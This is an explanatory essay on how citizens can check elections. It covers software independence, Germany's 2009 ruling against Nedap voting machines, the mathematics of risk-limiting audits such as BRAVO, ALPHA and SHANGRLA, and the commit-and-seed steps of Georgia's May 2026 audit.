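# Risk-Limiting Audits and End-to-End Verifiable Voting as Checks Citizens Can Make

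## Why is it hard for citizens to check an election?

Risk-limiting audits and end-to-end verifiable voting are two ways to check an election result without relying on the officials who announced it or the machines that counted it. In a risk-limiting audit, people draw paper ballots at random and read them until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. In end-to-end verifiable voting, each voter gets a receipt with a code for finding their encrypted vote on a public list, and election officials publish proofs that they tallied the listed votes correctly. Audits use statistics and receipts use cryptography, but both address the difficulty of letting the public check the count without letting anyone learn how another person voted.

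Citizens could check an election with little difficulty if votes were not secret. For example, in 2026 the Board of Advisors of the US Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that certifies voting machines, voted on whether to stop its members voting by proxy. An official read out the names, members answered aye or nay, and the official announced eight ayes and 24 nays. Anyone can recount the votes from the *Board of Advisors 2026 Annual Meeting Compiled Rough Transcript* (2026), which shows 24 nays but only seven ayes. Two names have no answer beside them, and the official soon afterwards took one of those members to be absent, so anyone who cared about the missing aye would only have to ask the other. Barbara Simons, a computer scientist on the board, told the same meeting that voting over the Internet was no problem so long as the votes were public.

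Citizens cannot settle doubts about a public election by asking people how they voted. People may refuse, forget or lie, and no record linking them to their ballots should exist to prove them wrong. Such a record would let voters sell their votes, and an employer or a relative could demand to see it. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* describes secrecy as the most important institutional protection of free elections.

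### Hand counts and counting machines

A box of paper ballots handles this conflict fairly well. The voter marks a ballot behind a screen, folds it and drops it into the box in front of everyone in the room. In the evening, poll workers open the box and sort the ballots into piles by vote while anyone who wants to can watch. Because the ballots have mixed in the box, onlookers cannot tell whose is whose, but they can see that every ballot came out of that box and which pile it went into.

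Anyone falsifying a paper election has to fool the people in one room after another. The German judges thought this took considerable effort and carried a very high risk of discovery. But each observer sees only one room, so confidence in a national total depends on other people having watched elsewhere.

When a machine counts the votes, an onlooker sees only voters approaching it and a printed total at the end of the day. The counting happens in software, out of view. A fault in that software can affect every vote on the machine and on every other machine running the same program.

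The outcome of an election is who won, as distinct from the exact totals. The margin is the winner's share of the votes minus the runner-up's share. Suppose 100,000 people vote, 52,000 for one candidate and 48,000 for the other, a margin of four percentage points. A scanner that misreads fifty ballots can't change the outcome, but software that credits 2,001 of the leader's ballots to the rival reverses it. An error affecting about 2% of ballots is therefore enough to change the outcome here, and a much smaller one would be enough in a closer race.

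A cast vote record is the machine's record of how it read one ballot. Its value as evidence depends on what people can compare it with. *Software Independence*, a documentation page from the US manufacturer VotingWorks, describes a common arrangement in which voters mark paper ballots by hand, without software, and scanners then produce cast vote records that auditors can compare with the paper. If a machine keeps votes only in its memory, auditors have nothing to compare its records with.

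### Software independence

In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) call a voting system software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may still have many faults, but any fault that changes the winner must leave evidence.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, tests whether a system is software-independent by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace any of its software with their own. If the adversary could change the winner without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. This is true of a touch-screen machine that stores votes only electronically. It is not true of hand-marked paper ballots read by an optical scanner, because a hand count of the paper can reveal a discrepancy with the scanner's count. Rivest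 used the adversary as a stand-in for all the ordinary mistakes that programmers make and testers miss, so the test matters even if nobody is trying to cheat.

Rivest's maxim was "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He thought it hopeless to rely on better testing with the budgets that elections have, because a single pair of transposed characters in the code can produce wrong results at unpredictable times. Running trial votes on some machines on election day is not conclusive either, since malicious code might recognise a trial, for instance through a signal from an accomplice at the keypad. Confirming that a machine runs the certified program is also not enough, because that program may itself contain errors.

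The Election Assistance Commission does make that last kind of check. Its field teams compute a hash, a short code derived from the software on a machine, and compare it with the code for the certified version. Brooke Watters, who directs testing there, told the advisers in 2026 that mismatches had mostly come from differences between versions and that no machine had been found with completely different software. These results are evidence against tampering, but they don't show that the certified software counts correctly. Simons told the same meeting that all large programs have bugs and that official testing will almost certainly miss some, so election offices need strong audits that use the paper ballots to check the computers.

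Software independence describes what people could detect, even if nobody checks. Rivest counted an optical-scan system as software-independent even in an election where nobody audits the paper, though he thought officials should never skip the audit. He also assumed that enough voters look at what they are casting. If a machine prints the wrong choices on a ballot and the voter doesn't read it, a hand count will reproduce the mistake.

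People who detect an error may still be unable to correct it. Rivest called a voting system strongly software-independent if officials can correct a wrong outcome without holding the election again, as they can by counting good paper records. In a weakly software-independent system, people can find out that the result is wrong but cannot recover the right one.

The definition is now part of US federal standards. Laboratories test voting machines against the Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*, and the commissioners unanimously adopted version 2.0 on 10 February 2021. Version 1.0 had allowed software independence without requiring it, according to the commission's *VVSG Comparison* (2025). Version 2.0 requires it, through either a system built around paper records or an end-to-end verifiable system.

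In practice, citizens can check an election only through audits of paper ballots. In February 2026, Haney, Dawkins and colleagues reported in *U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-end Verifiable Voting Systems* that end-to-end systems did not yet have technical specifications or evaluation procedures, so a manufacturer who built one would have no official test to pass.

The guidelines are binding only in states that adopt them by law. Since November 2023 the commission has certified new systems only against version 2.0, but states may keep using machines that it certified under older versions. Even so, most Americans vote on systems with paper records. The election news outlet Votebeat (2025) reported in March 2025 that nearly all states had moved to such systems, leaving Louisiana and some parts of Texas with machines that produced no paper record.

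A paper ballot helps voters check their votes only if they can read the part the scanner counts. Some machines print a summary of the voter's choices next to a barcode, and the scanner reads the barcode. Critics object that voters are then checking something other than what the machine counts. An executive order of March 2025, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, told the Election Assistance Commission to amend its voting system guidelines to require a "voter-verifiable paper record" and to bar counting votes from barcodes, with an exception for voters with disabilities. In May 2026 the commission was still discussing a proposed version 2.1 of the guidelines with its advisory boards (Election Assistance Commission, 2026).

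### The German judgment of 3 March 2009

German judges reached a stricter rule in a different way. In the 2005 election to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, about two million people in five states voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a pad beneath a picture of the ballot, guided by a small display. The machine stored their votes only on a removable memory module. When the polls closed, it added up the votes and could print the totals. Poll workers had a control unit that counted each voter, so they could check that the number of votes matched the number of voters, but nobody in the room could confirm that the machine had recorded each vote for the party the voter chose.

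Two voters challenged the result before the Bundestag, which rejected their objections in 2006, and then before the Constitutional Court. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of German hackers, told the Court that in tests on a closely related Dutch voting machine, someone with a little technical knowledge could swap a chip in under five minutes after brief training. The Interior Ministry answered that no voting method, including paper, is absolutely secure.

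Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derived the principle that elections are public from the constitution's commitments to democracy, the republic and the rule of law. It concluded that where voting machines are used, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The court did not need to decide how easy the machines were to rig. The rule covers the voter's own ballot as well as the total. An on-screen message confirming that the machine has registered a vote is not enough, because the voter would have to trust the machine being checked.

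The Ministry's main defence was that officials had checked the machines. The national metrology institute had examined a sample machine, the Ministry had approved the type, the manufacturer had declared each delivered machine identical to the sample, and local authorities had kept control of the machines. The judges held that no combination of these measures could make up for citizens being unable to verify the essential steps themselves. Such examinations take place long before polling day, and only specialists can evaluate them.

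The Ministry had refused to release the test reports on Nedap's voting machines, citing the company's secrets, and the complainants wanted both the reports and the source code published. The Court did not decide whether the secrecy was lawful, because even full publication would have done little to help citizens check the election. Most people cannot read code. One complainant had also pointed out that published code proves little about the copy in the polling station. The Nedap machine displayed a checksum, a code for confirming its software, but the software under suspicion calculated that checksum.

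Paper records would satisfy the Court's rule. The judges described machines that print each vote for the voter to inspect and then collect the printout, and systems in which the voter marks a paper ballot that a device records or scans. In both cases the voter confirms the record by eye before it is counted, and anyone can later recount the records by hand. The Bundestag had argued that the Nedap machines allowed something similar because officials could print all the stored votes as ballot slips. The Court rejected this argument because the slips would reproduce an electronic record that no voter had been able to verify. The judges left open whether some other technology could also satisfy the rule.

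The judges also rejected the Bundestag's argument that secret voting and public checking conflict, and that some loss of checking was therefore acceptable. They reasoned that marking the ballot is secret but casting and counting it are public, and that secrecy is no reason to stop voters from confirming that a machine has recorded their own votes correctly.

Voters can check a paper record of their vote inside a polling station, where they read it and leave it behind. Checking is harder once they have gone home, because any evidence that would convince them might also convince a vote buyer. Cryptographic receipts try to solve this problem. As Rivest described them, they let voters verify that the system captured their votes accurately without showing how they voted.

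The Court nevertheless let the 2005 result stand. There was no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or been tampered with, so the judges considered any effect on the Bundestag's composition marginal at most and gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in place. They added that the breach was unintentional and the law had been unclear. One complainant had already objected that the machines removed any means of proving manipulation. The objection has merit, because a software-dependent machine can change an outcome without leaving a sign. Finding no signs is therefore weaker evidence of a correct result than it would be after a paper election. But the alternative was to rerun part of a national election because something might have gone wrong.

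The judges struck down the ordinance on voting machines but left intact the statute that permits the machines. The Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines* therefore notes that the judgment does not ban voting computers in principle.

### Three ways for a citizen to take part

Rivest's test and the German rule differ over who must be able to find an error. For Rivest, it could be anyone but the adversary, such as a voter, official, technician, auditor, observer or member of the public. The German judges wanted every citizen to be able to find one. Citizens can take part in a check in three ways, each of which requires something different of them.

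Citizens who check an election in person examine the evidence themselves, by reading a printed ballot before casting it or looking up a receipt on the public list. Some checks can't be done any other way, because only the voter knows how they meant to vote. Nobody else can confirm that the ballot matches that intention without learning the vote.

Citizens can watch others check the result at a hand count, or at an audit where officials draw and read the ballots. Watching takes more patience than skill, though they have to know what a correct procedure looks like. They must also rely on other people to know what happened out of sight, such as where the ballots were kept overnight.

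Citizens who choose someone to check an election for them rely on a political party, a university or a friend who can program. End-to-end systems let voters delegate checks in this way. Haney and colleagues write that voters "or their designees" can look for an encrypted vote on the public list, and that any member of the public may write a program to verify the tally, though they expect that institutions will usually do it. Voters can safely hand over their receipts because a receipt does not show the vote.

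In 2005, German voters relied on the metrology institute to check for them, but they had not chosen it and could not read its reports, and no rival body could repeat its work from public documents. When the evidence is open to all, a careless or dishonest checker risks having another checker publish a different answer. Even then, the German judges would presumably not have accepted a chosen expert as the only safeguard, since their rule requires that citizens be able to verify the essential steps themselves.

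## How can a small sample of paper ballots confirm who won?

A risk-limiting audit can usually avoid most of the work of recounting every paper ballot by hand, which is slow and only repeats the machines' result when they were right.

The auditors start by assuming that the reported winner did not win. They draw ballots, read them and work out how surprising the sample would be if that were true. Votes for the reported winner make the assumption less plausible, and votes for other candidates make it more plausible. Once it is implausible enough, the auditors stop and confirm the winner. Otherwise, they continue until they have read every ballot, and the hand count replaces the reported result if the two differ.

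A bad sample can't overturn an election, because it only leads to more counting. An audit therefore cannot harm a correct outcome (Lindeman and Stark, 2012). The only remaining mistake is to stop counting too early when the reported winner actually lost.

### What the risk limit promises

The risk limit is the largest chance that an audit will stop early and confirm the wrong winner. If the limit is 5% and the machines named the wrong winner, there is at least a 95% chance that the auditors will go on to a full hand count and correct the result. This holds whether the cause was a programming error, a broken scanner or fraud, provided that the paper ballots show how people voted.

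Lindeman and Stark warn that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. If a state audited 1,000 contests and the machines had named the wrong winner in 20 of them, audits with a 5% risk limit would miss at most one of those 20 on average. The other 980 results would stand whatever the samples showed. On average, at most one in 1,000 final results would therefore be wrong. That share depends on how often the machines fail, which nobody needs to know to run the audit.

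A risk-limiting audit's guarantee covers only who won, not the exact totals, and it depends on the stored ballots being the ones voters cast. Lindeman and Stark write that without convincing evidence that nobody altered, added or lost ballots, an audit "might be mere theater".

### BRAVO, worked by hand

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes a rule for auditors who have only the reported result and the paper ballots. This kind of audit is called ballot polling because auditors sample ballots much as a pollster samples people, but without the errors that arise when people refuse to answer or lie.

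Suppose Alice reportedly beat Bob by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors start with the number 1. Each time they draw a ballot for Alice, they multiply the number by 1.1, and each time they draw one for Bob, they multiply it by 0.9. A ballot with no valid vote leaves it unchanged. When the number reaches 20, they stop and confirm that Alice won. If the first four ballots are for Alice, Alice, Bob and Alice, the number becomes 1.1, 1.21, 1.089 and then 1.198.

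The multipliers come from comparing two possible elections. If Alice has 55% of the votes, a random ballot is hers with probability 0.55. In a tie, the probability would be 0.50. A ballot for Alice is thus 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as likely in the reported election as in a tied one, and a ballot for Bob is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times as likely. The running number is how many times as likely the whole sample is under the reported result as under a tie. The auditors compare against a tie because, of all the elections Alice did not win, it is the hardest to distinguish from a win.

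The stopping point of 20 is 1 divided by the risk limit. It would be 10 for a 10% limit and 100 for a 1% limit.

If every ballot drawn were for Alice, the audit would end after 32. But each ballot for Bob lowers the number. A hundred ballots that split exactly 55 to 45 multiply it by about 1.65, and six such hundreds take it just past 20, so the audit needs about 600 ballots on average if the reported shares are right. By chance, about one audit in eight would finish within 200 ballots and about one in ten would need more than 1,200, according to a standard approximation. If the voters had actually split evenly, a typical hundred ballots would multiply the number by 0.6, and after 600 ballots it would be near 0.05.

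A closer race requires a much larger sample. If Alice reportedly won by 52% to 48%, the multipliers are 1.04 and 0.96. A typical hundred ballots then raises the number by only 8%, and the audit takes about 3,800 ballots on average. Each ballot for Alice raises the number by less, and a typical hundred ballots includes fewer extra ballots for her. Both effects are proportional to the margin, so the sample size is roughly proportional to one over the margin squared, and halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample.

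The number of people who voted hardly affects how many ballots auditors need to read. A random ballot has a 55% chance of being Alice's whether the boxes hold a hundred thousand ballots or ten million, and the rule depends on nothing else. In 2008, Californians cast 13.7 million ballots for president, and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculated that auditors could have confirmed his win there, at a 10% risk limit, by reading about 97 ballots. About 24 of them would have come from Los Angeles County, and perhaps one from the 14 smallest counties combined. For 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, Lindeman and colleagues found a median expected sample of 307 ballots.

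Sampling saves little work in a small election. If 5,000 people voted in a town and the result was 52 to 48, the audit would need an average of 3,800 draws.

Auditors sometimes can't find a ballot they drew. In the version of BRAVO in *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019), they treat a missing ballot as evidence against the reported winner. Otherwise, someone could help a false result pass the audit by removing ballots that contradict it.

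### Why the auditors may stop whenever they like

BRAVO is designed to let auditors check the running number after every ballot and stop as soon as it favours the reported winner strongly enough. This gives them hundreds of chances to be fooled by a lucky streak. In an ordinary statistical test, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance, such repeated checking would raise the chance of a mistake well above 5%.

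To see why it does no harm here, imagine a gambler who starts the audit with one dollar. Before each draw, the gambler bets a tenth of their money, at even odds, that the next ballot will be for Alice. A ballot for Alice multiplies the money by 1.1 and a ballot for Bob multiplies it by 0.9, so the gambler's money always equals the auditors' running number.

If Alice did not win, at most half of the valid votes are hers, so each bet is at best fair. Nobody can expect to profit from a series of such bets, no matter how they vary the stakes or when they stop.

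Suppose a thousand gamblers play this game separately, each starting with 1 dollar and stopping if they reach 20 dollars. On average, they can't end up with more than the 1,000 dollars they started with between them. If more than 50 of them reached 20 dollars on average, those winners alone would hold more than 1,000 dollars on average. So each gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality.

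The bound applies to the chance of reaching 20 at any point in the audit, however long it lasts. The auditors can therefore check after every ballot, stop for the night, or draw another thousand ballots if the first thousand were not enough. They can also stop sampling and count every ballot by hand. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) explains that anything that makes a full hand count more likely cannot increase the risk.

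The risk reaches 5% only when the true result is almost a tie. If Bob really won by 55% to 45%, the chance that the auditors would confirm Alice is at most one in 8,000. The same argument shows this when applied to the cube of the gambler's money. A ballot for Alice multiplies the cube by 1.331 and a ballot for Bob multiplies it by 0.729, so when only 45% of ballots are for Alice, the cube still shrinks on average. For the money to reach 20, the cube would have to reach 8,000.

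In practice, auditors rarely draw one ballot at a time. They draw a round of a few hundred or a few thousand and sort the list by storage box to save walking. They have to read the whole round before deciding whether to stop, because otherwise the ballots in the first boxes would count for more than the rest. Using BRAVO only at the end of a round wastes some evidence. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) presents a rule designed for rounds, ATHENA, and applies both rules to the 2016 presidential contests. It chooses a first round large enough to finish the audit nine times out of ten. For Florida, where the margin was 1.2 points, BRAVO needs a first round of 96,608 draws and ATHENA needs 46,563. For Alaska, where the margin was nearly 17 points, the first round falls from 590 draws to 295.

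BRAVO compares how likely the exact sample is in the two elections. Minerva, a related method, compares how likely a sample at least as good for the winner would be in each. Minerva is more efficient, but its risk limit has been proved only for audits that fix the sizes of all rounds before drawing any ballots. *PROVIDENCE* (2022) presents a more flexible method for audits in rounds, and Rhode Island's Board of Elections has used it.

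### Comparing each ballot with its machine record

In a ballot-comparison audit, the auditors first check that the machine's cast vote records add up to the reported totals. They then draw ballots at random, read each one by hand and compare it with the machine's record of that ballot. A polling audit does not use the cast vote records.

An audit can confirm who won by comparing a small random sample of paper ballots with the machines' records of those ballots. Suppose 10,000 people voted and the machines put Alice 1,000 votes ahead of Bob, a margin of 10 points. If Alice did not win, the records must overstate her lead by at least 1,000 votes. One wrong record can overstate it by at most two votes, which happens when a machine records a vote for Bob as a vote for Alice. At least 500 of the records, or 5%, must therefore be wrong. The chance that 60 random draws would miss all of them is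 at most 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. If all 60 ballots match their records, the audit therefore confirms Alice's win at a 5% risk limit.

Scanners make harmless mistakes, such as reading a faint mark as no vote, so auditors need a rule that tolerates a few. Lindeman and Stark give one for a 10% risk limit. With no errors, the sample size is 4.8 divided by the margin, so a 10-point margin (0.10) requires 48 ballots. At that margin, each error that overstated the winner's lead by one vote adds 14 ballots, and each that overstated it by two votes adds 70. Errors that understated the lead shorten the audit by somewhat less. For a 5% limit, the same rule gives about 62 ballots when there are no errors.

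Auditors calculate the margin slightly differently from usual, dividing the winner's lead by all ballots cast, including blank and spoiled ones, because the machine may have misread some of those too.

The closer the race, the more ballots a polling audit needs compared with a comparison audit. In a close race, nearly half of the ballots in a polling audit go against the winner even when the count is right, so the auditors have to detect a small surplus. In a comparison audit, nearly every ballot should match the machine's record of it, so the sample size is inversely proportional to the margin, and halving the margin only doubles the work. The figures below use BRAVO's formula and Lindeman and Stark's rule, both at a 5% risk limit, and assume that the machines made no mistakes.

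| Reported result | Margin | Ballots to read, polling | Ballots to read, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 20 points | about 150 | about 31 |
| 55–45 | 10 points | about 600 | about 62 |
| 52–48 | 4 points | about 3,800 | about 160 |
| 51–49 | 2 points | about 15,000 | about 310 |
| 50.5–49.5 | 1 point | about 60,000 | about 620 |

Comparison audits require more of the voting system, which must export a record for each ballot that auditors can match to the sheet of paper it describes. In 2012, according to Lindeman and Stark, no federally certified system in the United States reported its reading of every ballot. Auditors can get around this by scanning the ballots again on a second, unofficial system and auditing that one. If its count has the same winner and passes the audit, the audit also confirms the official winner. Merced County, California, did this in 2011 and confirmed the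 winners of two city contests by reading 198 ballots.

### Counting whole batches

Many election offices have subtotals for each precinct or box but no usable records for single ballots. These offices can draw whole batches at random, count them by hand and compare each count with the machine's subtotal.

Auditing whole batches takes much more work than auditing individual ballots, because a batch of a thousand ballots gives auditors little more information than a single ballot. Errors may be concentrated in a few batches, and auditors can find those only by drawing enough batches. Lindeman and Stark write that a random sample of 100 ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts.

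In *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) compare the methods for Connecticut, where people cast about 1.7 million ballots in 2024. At a 1-point margin and a 5% risk limit, a batch audit would require people to interpret more than 500,000 ballots, while a ballot-comparison audit would require around 1,200. The 1,200 figure is about twice the one in the table, presumably because their calculator allows for some scanning errors.

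Stark (2023) proposed that auditors use each batch's subtotal to create an artificial record for every ballot in it, then compare individual ballots with these records. Stark estimated that auditing a presidential contest in California this way would take about 70 ballots if officials had precinct subtotals and the reported results were accurate, compared with about 26,700 if the auditors counted whole batches. In a 2022 Georgia audit, officials counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark estimated that this method would have needed 1,300.

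### One question about averages

Alice and Bob's contest is the simplest kind. Other elections have many candidates, require two-thirds of the vote, or ask voters to rank the candidates. Until recently, each type needed its own statistical method. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) introduced a framework called SHANGRLA that reduces many of them to a single statistical question.

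The auditors first write down a set of statements that, if all true, mean the reported outcome is correct. For each statement, they choose a way of scoring ballots so that the statement is true exactly when the average score across all ballots is above one half. They then use the ballots they draw to test whether each average is above one half.

Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026), in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, illustrate this with two candidates, Alice and Bob. A ballot for Alice scores 1, a ballot for Bob scores 0 and any other ballot scores one half. With five ballots for Alice, four for Bob and one blank, the scores total 5.5 and average 0.55. In general, the average is one half plus half of Alice's margin over Bob as a share of all ballots, so it exceeds one half only if she got more votes than Bob.

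Other elections need different scores or more statements. If Carol is also standing, the auditors need to show that Alice beat Bob and that Alice beat Carol, and they can use the same ballots for both. If Alice needs two-thirds of the valid votes to win, a ballot for her scores three-quarters, a valid ballot for anyone else scores 0 and an invalid ballot scores one half. The average score is then one half if she has exactly two-thirds of the valid votes.

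Comparison audits fit the same scheme, but each ballot's score depends on whether the paper matches the machine's record. With a 10-point margin, a ballot scores 0.526 if the two match, half of that if the record overstated Alice's lead by one vote, and 0 if it overstated her lead by two votes. If 5% of ballots score 0 and all the others match, the average is exactly one half, so the threshold is 5%, as before.

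Testing several statements at once doesn't increase the risk of confirming a wrong outcome. If the reported outcome is wrong, at least one statement must be false, and the auditors would have to accept it to stop. The chance of that is at most the risk limit. But the audit's length depends on the statement that takes the most ballots to confirm. In an example in *RAIRE* (2019), a BRAVO audit would need on average about 45 ballots for one comparison, 246 for another and 6,885 for a third.

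A small sample can also confirm the winner of an instant-runoff election, in which officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first preferences and pass those ballots to the voters' next choices. With four candidates there are 24 possible orders of elimination, and 18 of them elect someone other than the reported winner. Auditors have to rule out all 18, but they can rule out each one by showing that a single step in it could not have happened. *RAIRE* uses the cast vote records to choose which steps to test, but much of Australia counts these elections by hand and has no such records. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023) uses the sample itself to make the choice. Its method tests several steps in each order and gives more weight to whichever has the most evidence building up against it.

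### Learning during the audit

BRAVO has a weakness because it sets the size of the gambler's bets from the reported result. Suppose the machines reported 55% for Alice and she really got 51%. The gambler stakes a tenth of the money each time, and those bets pay off in the long run only if Alice's true share is above about 52.5%. At 51%, the gambler will slowly go broke, and the audit will probably end in a full hand count that confirms Alice won. This doesn't put the outcome at risk, but it wastes a great deal of work.

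Lindeman and Stark's version of the rule guards against this by subtracting a little, for instance one point, from the winner's reported share. The gambler then bets less and can tolerate a larger reporting error, but the audit needs more ballots when the report was accurate. At 52% to 48%, their version takes about 3,860 ballots with a 10% risk limit, slightly more than plain BRAVO needs for a stricter limit of 5%.

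In *ALPHA* (2022), Stark lets the bets change as ballots are drawn. The auditors start with the reported result as their estimate of the average score and update it after each draw. In one version, they count the reported share as a set number of ballots already seen. If they give a reported 55% the weight of 100 ballots and the first 100 real ballots include only 51 for Alice, their estimate drops to 53%, and the next bet falls from 10% of the money to 6%. The risk limit still holds because the gambler chooses each stake before seeing the next ballot, and no way of choosing stakes can make a fair game profitable on average.

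The multiplier for a ballot with score x, when the current estimate is e, is 2(1 − e) + 4x(e − ½). With e = 0.55, the multiplier is 1.1 for a ballot that scores 1, 0.9 for a ballot that scores 0 and 1 for a blank. So BRAVO is the special case in which the auditors never revise their estimate.

The formula also covers comparison audits, where a matching ballot at a 10-point margin scores 0.526. A gambler who is certain that all the records are right can set e to 1 and stake everything. Each match then multiplies the money by 1.053, and 59 matches in a row take it past 20. The simple calculation with 5% of the records wrong also gives 59. A single vote for Bob recorded as one for Alice would leave that gambler with nothing, so auditors set e somewhat lower.

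ALPHA also lets auditors set each ballot aside after reading it, which BRAVO does not. This helps in smaller elections. Suppose a box holds 1,000 valid ballots, and 60 of the first 100 drawn are for Alice. If she only tied, 440 of the remaining 900 ballots must be hers, or 48.9%. Each further ballot for her is then slightly stronger evidence against a tie than it would be if the auditors had put the first 100 back. The calculation takes this into account, and if the auditors read every ballot, they know the result exactly.

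### Auditing who won a parliament

In a parliamentary system, the result that matters most is often which party can govern. Freestone and colleagues point out that auditors can confirm this without confirming every seat. The lower house of the Indian parliament has 543 seats, so a party needs 272 for a majority. If it reportedly won more than that, the auditors can leave some of its seats unconfirmed.

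Suppose a party reportedly won five seats and needs three for a majority. If it actually won fewer than three, it must have lost at least three of the five. The auditors test each seat separately and keep a running number for each. They multiply the three smallest numbers and stop when the product reaches 20. If those numbers are all 3, the product is 27 and the audit ends, although no seat on its own is close to being confirmed.

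How many ballots this saves depends on which seats the auditors sample. Reading more ballots in a seat the party actually lost is wasted effort, because the evidence that it won there will not grow. Freestone and colleagues tested rules that send auditors to the seats with the weakest evidence, and rules that skip seats where the sample suggests the reported winner lost. In simulations, including some based on India's 2014 election, auditing the majority took up to almost a thousand times fewer ballots than auditing every seat the party reportedly won. The drawback is that a voter in a skipped seat learns who will govern but not whether the right person represents them.

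### Ranked elections with several winners

The single transferable vote has been harder to audit. Voters rank the candidates, and officials fill several seats over a series of rounds. They elect candidates who reach a quota, transfer part of the weight of those candidates' ballots to the voters' next choices, and eliminate the weakest candidates in turn. A tiny change in an early round can affect all the later ones. Heitzmann (2026) found in *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* that one candidate in a 2012 Scottish council election exceeded the quota by 0.37 of a vote, and that a shortfall of that size would have changed who won another seat. Confirming a result that close would require a full recount.

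Other close calls don't affect who wins. In one district of Portland, Oregon, in 2024, two candidates tied for last place with 1,141 votes each. An audit of every step of the count would need a full recount to settle which of them should have been eliminated first. But whichever candidate remained was sure to be eliminated soon afterwards, so the order did not change who was elected.

Heitzmann's solution is to map every path the count could have taken if the tallies were wrong by up to some number of votes. If every path ends with the same winners, the auditors only have to show that the true count followed one of them. *STV Audit Graphs* (Heitzmann, 2026) extends this from one variant of the system to others and applies it to a Senate election in the Australian state of Victoria, with 65 candidates, six seats and about 4.1 million ballots. The map shows that changing the winners would have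 required altering at least 11,500 ballots. An earlier method had already produced a way to change them by altering about 16,000, so the true minimum is between those two numbers.

### Knowing how many ballots there are

All of these methods assume that every ballot has a known chance of being drawn, which depends on the ballot manifest, the list of boxes and the number of ballots in each. If the manifest leaves out a box, its ballots can never be drawn, and if it gives the wrong number for a box, the ballots there will be drawn too often or too rarely. Fuller and colleagues note that errors about as large as the margin are enough to void the risk limit. Officials usually count the ballots in every box by hand instead of copying the scanners' numbers, because the audit is meant to work even if the scanners are wrong.

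In large elections, preparing the manifest can take far longer than the audit itself. Fuller and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 95% to 99% of the total time in large states with moderate margins. The small samples in the table above can therefore make the work look smaller than it is.

Their alternative is to audit the manifest as well. Officials first estimate the size of each batch, for example by weighing it or measuring the height of the stack, and check that the scanner's count is close to the estimate. They then draw some batches at random, giving larger ones a higher chance, and count their ballots exactly. If all of these counts agree closely with the scanner's, then only a small share of the ballots is likely to be in batches with seriously wrong counts. The auditors add the small chance that this conclusion is wrong to the risk of the whole audit.

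Fuller and colleagues calculate that, for California with a 3-point margin, this would make a comparison audit about 438 times faster and a polling audit about 27 times faster. These figures come from a model of how long each task takes, so an actual audit may save less time. The rough estimates also have to be trustworthy, since the scanner's numbers are checked against them.

Fuller and colleagues also address the difficulty of finding the paper ballot that matches a given record. When voters feed their own ballots into a scanner, the ballots fall into a bin in a jumbled order, which protects secrecy. Many scanners can print a random identifier on each ballot, but auditors would still have to search half a batch on average to find the right one. Fuller and colleagues propose that auditors instead pick a ballot at random, read its identifier and look up the record.

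An attacker could exploit this by printing the same identifier on several ballots, which would leave other records with no paper ballots to check them against. The auditors therefore check whether any identifier appears twice in the sample. Repeats tend to appear early in the sampling, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. For Connecticut at a 1-point margin, the method needs 55% fewer ballots than the best polling audits. But unlike in the other methods, the sample grows with the number of ballots cast, so polling is the better choice in very large elections unless the race is close.

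## What can an observer at an audit see, and what must be taken on trust?

A risk limit holds only if officials follow the procedure behind it. In Georgia an outsider can check much of that procedure, because the public can watch and officials release the files afterwards. After its primaries on 19 May 2026, the state audited the Republican contest for US senator and the Democratic contest for governor, with a risk limit of 5%. County workers compared hand counts of whole batches of ballots with the machines' tallies.

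### Georgia's audit of May 2026

Officials first had to commit to the machines' tallies without showing them to the people who would do the counting. At 11:52 a.m. on 28 May, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger posted the hash of the tally file on social media. Georgia computes the hash with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same code.

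The Georgia Secretary of State's *Audit Information* page explains that officials kept the tallies secret before an audit in December 2022 because people might otherwise have suspected that the counters had a "number to hit".

The file and the ballot manifests are now public, so anyone with a laptop can compute the file's hash and compare it with the posted one. They can also add up the tallies, which cover every batch in the state, and check whether they match the reported totals. If they didn't match, even a perfect hand count of some batches would not confirm the reported result.

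*Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026) describes the next step, in which the Secretary of State's office opened its doors to the public and twenty participants each rolled a ten-sided die to produce a twenty-digit seed. Software computes the sample from the seed, and the same seed, files and program always produce the same list of batches. An observer can check the dice by watching, but needs the program to check the list. If officials had swapped an awkward batch for a convenient one, the observer's list would differ from theirs.

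The tallies must be fixed before the dice roll because the roll sets the seed, which determines which batches people will count. If someone falsifies the tallies of 50 batches out of 1,000 before the roll, a sample of 60 will probably catch at least one. Someone who could wait until after the roll could compute the sample and falsify only batches outside it. Every hand count would then match the reported tally, and the audit would confirm the wrong winner. The manifest must be fixed too, since reordering it after the roll could change which ballots the seed selects.

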